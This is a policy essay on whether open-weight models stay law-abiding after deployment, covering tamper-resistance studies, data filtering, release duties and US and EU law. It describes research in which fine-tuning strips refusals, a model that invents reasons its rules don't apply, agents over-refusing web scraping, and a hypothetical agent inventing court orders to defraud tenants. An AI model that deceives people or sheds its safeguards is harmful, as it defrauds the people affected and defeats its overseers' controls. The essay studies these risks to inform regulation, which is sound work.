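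A dispute about a letter sent in 2024 may depend on the law as it stood in 2024, even if the law has since changed. Prior and colleagues found that capable models, including the open DeepSeek V3.2, sometimes applied the current version to older facts.

Location causes a similar problem. The same weights run in Munich and in Manchester, and they contain no record of where a particular copy is running or which tenants it is writing to, though the deployer usually knows both.

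### Could the deployer supply the law?

One solution would be for the developer to train a general disposition to obey the law into the weights, and for the deployer to give the model the current rules for its task and location. The developer could also train in rules that would need little updating. For example, inventing a court order to get money is unlawful almost everywhere and is likely to remain so. Rules about the form of a tenant's objection would fit better in the deployer's instructions.

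The purchasing study gives the best evidence that this could work with open weights. With no regulation in their instructions, the twelve models chose a certified supplier 0–8% of the time. When the deployer added one sentence saying that state law required certified suppliers, and nothing mentioned a fine, eleven of the models chose one at least 96% of the time and GLM did 83% of the time. The models had some disposition to obey the law once the deployer told them what it required.

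The scraping results show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Kimi's compliance rose from 4.7% with links to 62.7% with the full text, but the full-text prompt also warned that disobedience might break the law, so the text may not account for the whole increase. Supplying the text also helped some agents tell the two kinds of site apart. Compared with a bare reminder to follow a site's rules, it raised Gemini's compliance from 26.8% to 75.2% and cut its over-refusal from 12.6% to 1.5%. Qwen3 Max's behavior hardly changed, which suggests that supplying the rules does little for a model that is only weakly disposed to follow them.

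Lichkovski and colleagues put the relevant EU articles into the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it to comply, but its behaviour barely changed. They tested only one, now outdated, model, and their estimates were imprecise. The purchasing study may have had a better result because someone had already turned the regulation into a short instruction about the specific choice the chatbot faced. With the EU articles, the model had to work out how general provisions applied to a particular action. If so, a deployer would have to do much of the legal work as well as supply the text.

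The text given to a model also has to be accurate and current. When Imperial and colleagues pasted a site's rules into the prompt, the share of sites where Kimi checked the live robots.txt fell from 78.7% to 0.3%. An agent like that would probably follow an outdated or forged copy. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which old documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

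Ordinary web search isn't a dependable substitute for a deployer who keeps the rules up to date. In the German study, its gains were unstable, and it made models favour new law even when an older version applied. Prior and colleagues got better results with a system that worked out the date of the facts and gave the model only the provisions in force on that date.

A property firm could set up something similar for housing law, if it knew it needed to. It could also leave the rules out or tell the agent to ignore them, and judging by Kimi's 9.5%, it might meet little resistance. The arrangement also depends on a disposition that the firm cannot see and that a modifier's fine-tuning may already have weakened.

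## Does law-following survive changes to the weights?

A model's disposition to obey the law comes from training, and further training can change it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive such changes, whether someone makes them on purpose or by accident. Most measurements of it cover only one safeguard, the refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is fairly similar to law-following, though not the same, since developers train both into the weights and both can lead a model to turn down its user's instructions.

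### Deliberate changes

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Some modifications imitated a user adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and the rest imitated an attacker. For each combination of model and modification, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, on the assumption that a real attacker would also try more than once.

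They then sent each modified model a set of harmful requests and scored its answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the harmfulness scores could be misleading. One modified version of Qwen3-8B scored very high for harmfulness, but its accuracy on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would probably have given poor help with anything difficult.

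All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences against tampering. The most resistant of the five lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But few people would choose to download it, because it scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

The 21 models are small, with at most 8 billion weights, and some weren't very safe to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any modification. But being larger doesn't seem to protect a model much. In a smaller set of trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.93. OpenAI had a similar result with gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe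 requests close to 0% and left its abilities intact.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence for this attack, and it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. The same defence failed against the full attack, though it might still protect a careless modifier whose data contained a few harmful examples.

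### Harmless fine-tuning

The modifier in the rent case used no bad examples, but the model's refusals still weakened. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models, using five ordinary datasets that contained nothing intended to weaken refusals. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

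Fine-tuning on general-purpose instructions and answers weakened refusals in most models, while fine-tuning on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 general-purpose instructions and answers, it began its reply with a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused. The general-purpose instructions raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, and to as much as 84% when the researchers retrained all the weights rather than a small added set.

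But a modifier can't rely on the type of data. In one model, OLMo-2-13B, the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Results also vary by chance, differing by as much as 26 points when Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with a different random starting point. It's hard to say whether a few thousand firm business letters are more like general instructions or maths problems. Even a modifier who had safely used the same letters once would have to test the next version.

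Changing a model's weights can make it less honest as well as less likely to refuse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. They never rewarded lying and told the models to stay truthful, but the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% in Llama and from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% in Qwen. These increases are small, about three more misleading pitches per thousand in Llama's case, but their direction is worrying for anyone who wants to train a rent-collecting agent on whichever letters bring in the most money.

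Accidental damage may have a simple remedy. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), several finished models received further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Harmful requests on a standard test then succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the safety examples from the models' original training returned the rate to about 2%. A modifier who has such examples needs little expertise to use them, but the developer usually holds the originals.

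### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning certain dangerous facts. If a modifier then removes the model's refusals, it will answer dangerous requests but provide little useful information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of all documents, including much harmless biology. Even their more elaborate filter, which used a second AI model to check suspicious documents, needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

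The researchers tested the models with questions about fairly harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one and about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach the missing material back, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. That was more than ten times the resistance of defences that developers add after the main training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the defences added after the main training.

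O'Brien and colleagues caution that their models were small and not very capable, and that 10,000 steps isn't much training. A filtered model could also answer the questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers much less protection against someone who can find the documents.

OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss and saw little effect. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company roughly halved the material it used from several biology-related datasets. They then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without the same reduction, to stop refusing, and compared them. The two scored similarly on general tests and also on biology, where gpt-oss should have scored lower if the reduction had worked.

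The two results don't really conflict. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents, and a model trained on half the textbooks on a subject may still learn most of it. OpenAI also had to compare two different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues could train the same model with and without the filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend on how developers do it, and they complain that developers often don't publish how much they filtered.

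### Knowledge and disposition

Filtering training data protects against abilities that require specific facts. Casper and colleagues find that it can build durable safeguards when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering, but not for what they call propensities, such as a tendency to produce abuse or to refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, which developers can find and remove. They suggest that propensities don't depend on such facts, and that a little later training can bring them out or suppress them.

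Cao and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can comply with harmful requests even when its internal activity still distinguishes them from harmless ones. They built a simple statistical test that used the original model's internal activity to separate the two kinds of request, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the test still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, just before the answer began, where the activity for harmful requests had become more like the activity for harmless ones. So the fine-tuning had weakened whatever turns the difference into a refusal, without erasing the difference itself. The test doesn't show that the model uses this information, but its presence makes forgetting seem a poor explanation.

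Law-following is a disposition that depends on knowledge. An agent that collects rent lawfully has to know what a court order is, when a landlord may evict a tenant and what counts as a false statement. If a developer filtered all of that out of the training data, the agent would be worse at obeying the law but might be no worse at breaking it, because inventing a court order takes no specialist knowledge. Filtering out accounts of fraud wouldn't help much either, because the court judgments and news reports that describe frauds in detail also teach a model that fraud is illegal. O'Brien and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

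The method can still prevent the narrow class of crimes that require rare technical knowledge. A model without useful knowledge of how to make a biological weapon can't give much help from memory, even if it doesn't refuse. But most of the legal violations an office agent might commit don't require such knowledge.

### The nearest tests of law-following

No published study appears to have tested directly whether law-following survives modification. The studies of scraping, copyright and purchasing changed the agents' instructions but not their weights. Several experiments from 2026 come close, because they trained a model to follow written rules or to have good traits and then trained it further.

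*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, chose crews for trading ships. The researchers first trained the model on many documents about an invented charter, a set of rules that dispatchers should follow even when a cheaper crew is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

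The researchers repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 2% of the examples (164) with ones that put profit ahead of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and its compliance fell sharply as obeying became more expensive. Yet in conversation it showed about the same knowledge of the charter as before and endorsed it about as often. Someone who tested the model only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

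A modifier who collected 3,000 real letters from debt collectors could easily include 60 (also 2%) that contain bluffs about legal action. But it would be wrong to expect the same collapse, because the charter was fictional, and a model's training data contains far more support for a prohibition on fraud than for an invented shipping rule. Baines and colleagues also used a lighter training process than a large developer would.

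In the same study, even the fine-tuning examples that consistently followed the charter illustrated only five of its seven rules. GLM followed the other two, which appeared only in the earlier documents, 53% of the time. That is better than the 19% for a model never trained on the charter, but no developer could write examples for every statute, so a law-following model would constantly have to apply laws that its examples didn't cover.

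Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, in several stages on a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and against dishonesty. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests in a particular form. Halfway through this second training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a copy without the constitution training. By the end, the two rates were about the same. In 92% of the constitution-trained model's harmful answers, its written reasoning included an argument that its rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the other copy. A model that finds exceptions to its rules this readily would also be bad at interpreting statutes.

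Reminding the model of its constitution didn't bring its refusals back close to their earlier level. This suggests that a deployer may not be able to make up for a damaged disposition by putting the law in the instructions. Some of the training did last, however. On a separate honesty test, the constitution-trained model hardly lied more than before, while lying increased more in the ordinary copy.

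Evidence from OpenAI is more encouraging. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and fairness in realistic situations, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model given the same fine-tuning. Its medical answers deteriorated almost as much as the other model's, by 0.31 against 0.35 on one test. The training on good traits seems to have limited how far the damage spread but done little to stop the model from learning what the fine-tuning directly taught. The comparison model had skipped this stage of training, so the researchers can't tell whether the good traits made the difference or whether any training of that length would have.

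*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers similar evidence for harmless changes. In a single run, further training on unrelated material gradually wore away a behaviour researchers had installed in Qwen3-32B, but more slowly if the model had first trained on documents about how it should behave.

If law-following behaves like these traits, a model might stay fairly honest while learning to write more assertive letters. It would probably still learn to lie about court orders if someone trained it to.

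### One person pays, and the rest download

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so tamper resistance can only make safeguards harder to remove. They add that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars.

As an invented example, suppose that removing a model's safeguards costs $1,000 in labour and computing, and that 5,000 people want a version without them. If each of them had to do the work, it would cost $5 million in total, and many would give up. But one person can do it and publish the result, and everyone else then pays perhaps $1 to download it. If the developer made the safeguards a hundred times harder to remove, the first person would have to pay $100,000, but the other 4,999 would still pay $1 each.

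The higher price helps only if it deters everyone who might remove the safeguards first. A hobbyist probably won't spend $100,000, but a criminal group might, and so might a firm that plans to sell access to the result. The price is now low enough that plenty of people do it. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that a quick search of Hugging Face turned up some 7,000 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

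Filtering knowledge out of the training data doesn't avoid the problem. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main expense would be good material to retrain the model on, and they note that the larger set of research datasets and tests that included theirs cost more than $200,000 to produce. That expense is a serious obstacle for the first person to retrain the model, but not for someone who downloads a version with the knowledge already restored.

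A defence that a determined attacker can remove in an afternoon may still prevent many accidents, because firms that fine-tune a model for harmless purposes don't want weaker safeguards and won't seek them out. Suppose 1,000 such firms each fine-tune the same model. If refusals weakened as often as in Cao and colleagues' experiment, about 610 of the firms would end up with a less safe model. If the developer could halve that rate, about 305 fewer would. The firms' actual rate could be much higher or lower, since the researchers didn't choose their datasets to represent what firms do.

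### What a legal standard could demand

Nobody knows how to build safeguards that survive every modification. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that no current method gives hard guarantees of safety. If a law required such safeguards, a developer could comply only by keeping its weights private.

A more reasonable standard would require a model's law-following to survive the ordinary changes that honest users make. A tester could fine-tune the model several times on each of a range of harmless datasets, including business letters, and compare its behaviour before and after. The tester would have to run the model as an agent, because the charter experiment shows how little a conversation can reveal. Good tasks to start with would be the toner-buying task from the purchasing study and one in which lying would make money.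 The standard should also count any loss of general ability, because otherwise a developer could pass by releasing a nearly useless model.

The pass mark is difficult to set. In Cao and colleagues' study, each of the eight models had several harmless fine-tunings that weakened its refusals, so most of today's open models would probably fail a strict mark. Until the methods improve, a legislature could ask developers to measure the loss, publish the figures and warn modifiers about the kinds of data that cause the most damage. It could also ask them to publish training examples that modifiers can mix into their own data. Such examples restored refusals in the chemistry experiment, though nobody has shown that they would restore law-following.

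The safest assumption is that anyone who deliberately tries to remove a model's refusals will succeed. The standard would then concern what the model can do without them. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI accepts that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. If the danger comes from rare technical knowledge, a regulator could also expect the developer to filter its training data and show that the filter worked. Neither testing nor filtering would do much about the rent letters, because any model that can write a convincing business letter can write a false one.

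## What could the law require before release?

A release duty is a legal obligation that a developer must meet before publishing a model's weights. At that stage, the developer can still respond to any problem it finds by retraining the model, delaying its release or keeping it private.

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons for not relying only on penalties after harm. Lawbreaking by an AI agent may be hard to detect, a victim may struggle to prove what caused the harm, and the company responsible may be unable to pay. They conclude that, where the stakes are high, the law should stop people from deploying agents that don't follow the law. Open weights probably make all these problems worse. In the rent case, a tenant may not know that an AI agent wrote the letter, let alone which model it used or who had modified it.

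Without a legal duty, each developer sets its own standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. OpenAI delayed its open-weight release in 2025, citing safety concerns. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 that year without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

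### The cost of a flaw that nobody can recall

Suppose a flaw in a model causes harm *h* every month. If the model is closed and the developer fixes the flaw after one month, the total harm is *h*. If the model is open and people use the flawed copies for 24 months, the total is 24*h*.

This calculation assumes that the flaw does the same harm each month in both models, that the closed model's developer finds it within a month, and that nobody repairs or replaces an open copy for two years. The last assumption is the least realistic, and the table shows what happens when it changes.

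| Situation | Total harm over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Closed model, repaired after 1 month | *h* |
| Open model, every copy stays in use | 24*h* |
| Open model, half the holders switch to a corrected version after 1 month | 12.5*h* |
| Open model, use of the flawed version falls by 10% every month | about 9.2*h* |

Defenders of open models can reply that outsiders find flaws the developer would have missed. Casper and colleagues agree that open weights help with this, noting that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Suppose a closed model's developer takes six months to notice the flaw, for a total of 6*h*. Outside researchers find the same flaw in an open model within a month and publish a correction, which 80% of holders install. The total is *h* for the first month plus 0.2 × 23*h* for the remaining 23 months, or 5.6*h*,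 slightly less than for the closed model.

So openness can be the better option, but only if people find the flaw quickly and nearly everyone installs the fix. Someone who exploits the flaw on purpose won't install it, and a property firm that doesn't read its agent's letters probably doesn't follow safety research. Outside researchers also need permission to look for flaws. Casper and colleagues complain that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some use licence terms or technical obstacles to hinder them. A release duty could include a promise not to sue such researchers, which would place very little burden on the developer.

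The arithmetic also affects how much a developer should spend on testing. Under the original assumptions, catching the flaw before release prevents 24 months of harm if the model is open and one month if it is closed, so a test could be worth 24 times as much for the open model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop, similarly recommends a higher standard of testing for open models because developers can do less about them after release.

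### Testing the original and modified copies

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require an AI agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before anyone deploys it. They favor this most for government agents, but the law could also require a model to pass the same test before its developer publishes the weights.

A meaningful test would have to be large. Suppose the law allowed no more than one fraudulent letter in 10,000. A tester who ran the agent 30,000 times and saw no fraud could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. Software can run that many trials, but the result only applies to situations like the ones tested, and the tester of an open model doesn't know what instructions and tools the model will be given or which tenants it will deal with. At a minimum, the tests should include an employer in a hurry, since urgency was enough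 to make every model in the toner study ignore the environmental rule under some wordings.

The original model in the rent case might well pass, so the developer would have to test modified copies too. Casper and colleagues list changes besides fine-tuning that can impair a model's safety. People often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They also merge models or prune them by removing some of the weights. A rule could require tests after each of these ordinary changes.

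No developer could test every modified version of a model. Even a single kind of fine-tuning varies in its data, length and the size of each change to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that nobody yet knows in general which tests are redundant. They also worry that without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that do well in an evaluation but fail elsewhere. A regulator could make this harder by keeping some of the fine-tuning datasets secret until the test.

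Such a duty would change what most developers report. OpenAI, which tested modified copies of gpt-oss, is the exception. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten open-weight model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten developers. Six developers reported choosing training data with safety in mind, and none reported a staged release. Some may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

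### Staged access before publication

In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and publishes the weights later if nothing serious goes wrong. Suppose 1% of the eventual users try the model for three months. The flaw from the earlier calculation would cause about 0.03*h* of harm during the trial. If the trial has an even chance of revealing the flaw, and the developer fixes whatever it reveals, the expected harm falls from 24*h* to about 12*h*. However, everyone else has to wait three months for the model.

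The developer will learn much less from the trial if users can only chat with the model. In the rent case, users would have needed to fine-tune it. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service: customers upload training examples, and the developer modifies and runs the model on its own machines. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using this service as a step towards open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people might misuse the model. If a customer uploaded a few thousand firm business letters, the developer could test the modified model and find that its refusals had weakened.

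Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness depend on how well its developer has shown that the model is safe. Most models could remain fully open. If a model exceeds a risk threshold but would be useful to science, the developer could offer downloads only to verified researchers, as UK Biobank does with health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that never gives them the weights. To move to a more open tier, the developer might present a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support specific claims about safety. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never qualify for any open tier.

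A verified researcher who downloads the weights could still leak them. Some technical methods avoid handing over a complete working copy. In a split deployment, the user runs part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on a server. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and that constant communication with the server slows the model down. Another method, homomorphic encryption, could let people hold an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has encrypted for it. Existing tools handle models with only tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

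### Disclosure and approval

The law could require developers to disclose what they have done, even if it doesn't require a particular result. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow, and any tests of how reliably the agents obey. They also suggest requiring developers to write and assess a plan for making their agents follow the law.

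The deployer of an open-weight model writes its instructions, so the developer would need to disclose which laws it covered in training. A property firm in Munich could then learn whether the developer had trained the model to follow German tenancy law or only to avoid serious crimes such as fraud, and which rules the firm had to add to the instructions itself.

These statements would be hard to check from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic "proof of training", which could let a developer show that it had applied a particular safety method or left certain data out. For models with billions of weights, this currently requires too much computation to be practical. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's records and its own tests.

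The most demanding option is an approval system like the one for new medicines, in which the developer must satisfy a regulator that the model is safe before releasing it. O'Keefe and colleagues think the basic case for this is clear, since the state has an interest in ensuring that people and agents obey its most fundamental laws. But they warn that a badly designed system could seriously harm innovation and personal liberty, and that strictly limiting who may possess powerful agents could create other dangers. They are unsure which of these requirements private developers should face.

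Requiring approval before release suits open weights well in one respect, because the regulator can refuse before any copies exist. But a mistaken approval would be as hard to reverse as the release itself, so the regulator would need enough staff to examine each model thoroughly. The European unit that evaluates AI models currently has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

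### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. It would have required their developers to set up safety governance before training began.

California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model under this law by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That clearly includes publishing the weights for download. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which leaves room for a staged trial but doesn't require one.

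The law applies to "frontier models", whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model that used 100 billion weights for every token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The law would not cover such a model, though it could easily be good enough to write rent letters.

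A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report with fairly basic information, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a general plan for managing such risks. So if a large developer's plan included testing modified copies before release, the developer would have to test them, but the law doesn't require the plan to include such testing.

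A developer may publish the report at the same time as the weights. By the time an outside expert notices a serious gap in the testing, people might already have downloaded thousands of copies. Requiring the report a month before the weights would give critics time to object while the developer could still respond.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version signed in December 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". But Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought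 the law close to California's.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaces the earlier text and takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the prohibition. Its definition of "deploy" and its transparency report match California's. It adds that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement with a new state office. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than approval. A large developer that fails to publish a required document or follow its own safety plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

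### Would these laws cover the rent letters?

Both states define catastrophic risk in the same way. The developer must consider foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve something on a short list that includes expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

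The list also includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This includes theft "by false pretense", which means obtaining property by lying. An agent that invents court orders to make tenants pay, while nobody reads its letters, might well fit this description. But if each tenant lost $1,000, the agent would have to deceive more than a million tenants for the losses to exceed $1 billion. Losses from letters sent by thousands of firms might together reach that sum, but it is unclear from the definitions whether they would count as a single incident.

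Legislators deliberately kept SB 53 narrow. According to another California State Assembly analysis, they amended the bill to fold a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and to require safety plans only from large developers. The law's findings say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The findings don't mention ordinary lawbreaking by such models, although it requires much less capability.

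### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has normally required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on their models. Open models can be exempt. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, no charge for the model, and public access to its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* adds that a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a further licence once the number of users passes a threshold.

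The exemption removes some paperwork that a modifier or deployer might have used. The developer of an exempt model must still have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Those duties mainly concern how the developer made the model, and meeting them wouldn't show whether the model deceives tenants.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of such models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than the American definitions of catastrophic risk. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it sets no threshold of deaths or dollars. A regulator could perhaps argue that a widely copied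 model's tendency to defraud people qualifies. But the category is for the most capable models, and a smaller model could write the same letters without being covered.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. This comes close to a release duty, though the code's purpose is wider than keeping models within the law.

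The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For open weights, the power to act before release matters most. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

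The EU also revised the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations, and wider restrictions on uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time. The deepfake restrictions show that legislators can target a specific kind of unlawful conduct without waiting for it to become catastrophic, but they are much narrower than a general duty to release law-following models.

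### A modest addition

None of these laws requires a developer to test whether its model obeys ordinary law before publishing the weights. A legislature could narrow this gap fairly easily by requiring the transparency report to include results from law-following tests before and after harmless fine-tuning. New York's office can already consider further reporting rules, but only in keeping with the act's purpose, which mainly concerns catastrophic risk.

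The requirement would have to cover capable general-purpose models below the 10²⁶ threshold, including some from small developers, to reach the model in the rent case. A public body could keep small developers' costs down by writing the tests and running them for free.

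## Can governments restrict release, and would it help?

If the law required developers to test a model before publishing its weights, some models would fail, and the law would have to stop their developers from publishing them. In the United States, that might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Even then, a developer in another country might publish an equally capable model.

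### Are weights speech?

The argument that weights are speech begins with computer code, because if code is speech, weights might be too. In the 1990s, American export rules restricted how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, could share an encryption program he had written. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court agreed that the source code was speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

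*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay in the American law and security publication Lawfare, rejects the comparison. Written while California's SB 1047 was still before the legislature, it argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights only give instructions to a machine. It adds that nobody writes a model's weights or can read them. Another Lawfare essay, by contrast, treats language models as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it concedes that this is contestable.

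Whether model weights count as speech affects how much the government has to prove. If weights are pure speech, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it. According to the essay on SB 1047, a court would probably apply the more lenient intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could restrict speech no more than that interest required. The Supreme Court has accepted even the prevention of petty crime as a substantial interest, which helps a law aimed at the rent letters, since they are much closer to petty crime than to catastrophe. But the government would find it harder to justify keeping a whole model private because a small share of its letters are false than because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

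The content of the test also matters. The SB 1047 essay agrees that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. A test of whether an agent lies to get money is much less likely to be struck down, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way. This seems sensible, because the protections would add little burden if weights turn out not to be speech, and without them a court could throw out the whole scheme years after it began.

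American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it is published. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide promptly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must review the decision quickly. A similar scheme for model weights might require the regulator to publish the standard a model must meet, decide within 30 days, and defend any refusal in court with its test results.

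Clear standards would be harder to combine with secret tests. If the regulator kept some of its fine-tuning datasets secret, a developer could complain that it could not know what the law required. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing in advance the kinds of data it would use and disclosing the datasets after the tests.

A strict test can be constitutional even if today's models fail it. The SB 1047 essay compares it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The essay argues that a standard would be unconstitutional if regulators deliberately made it impossible to meet, or rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them.

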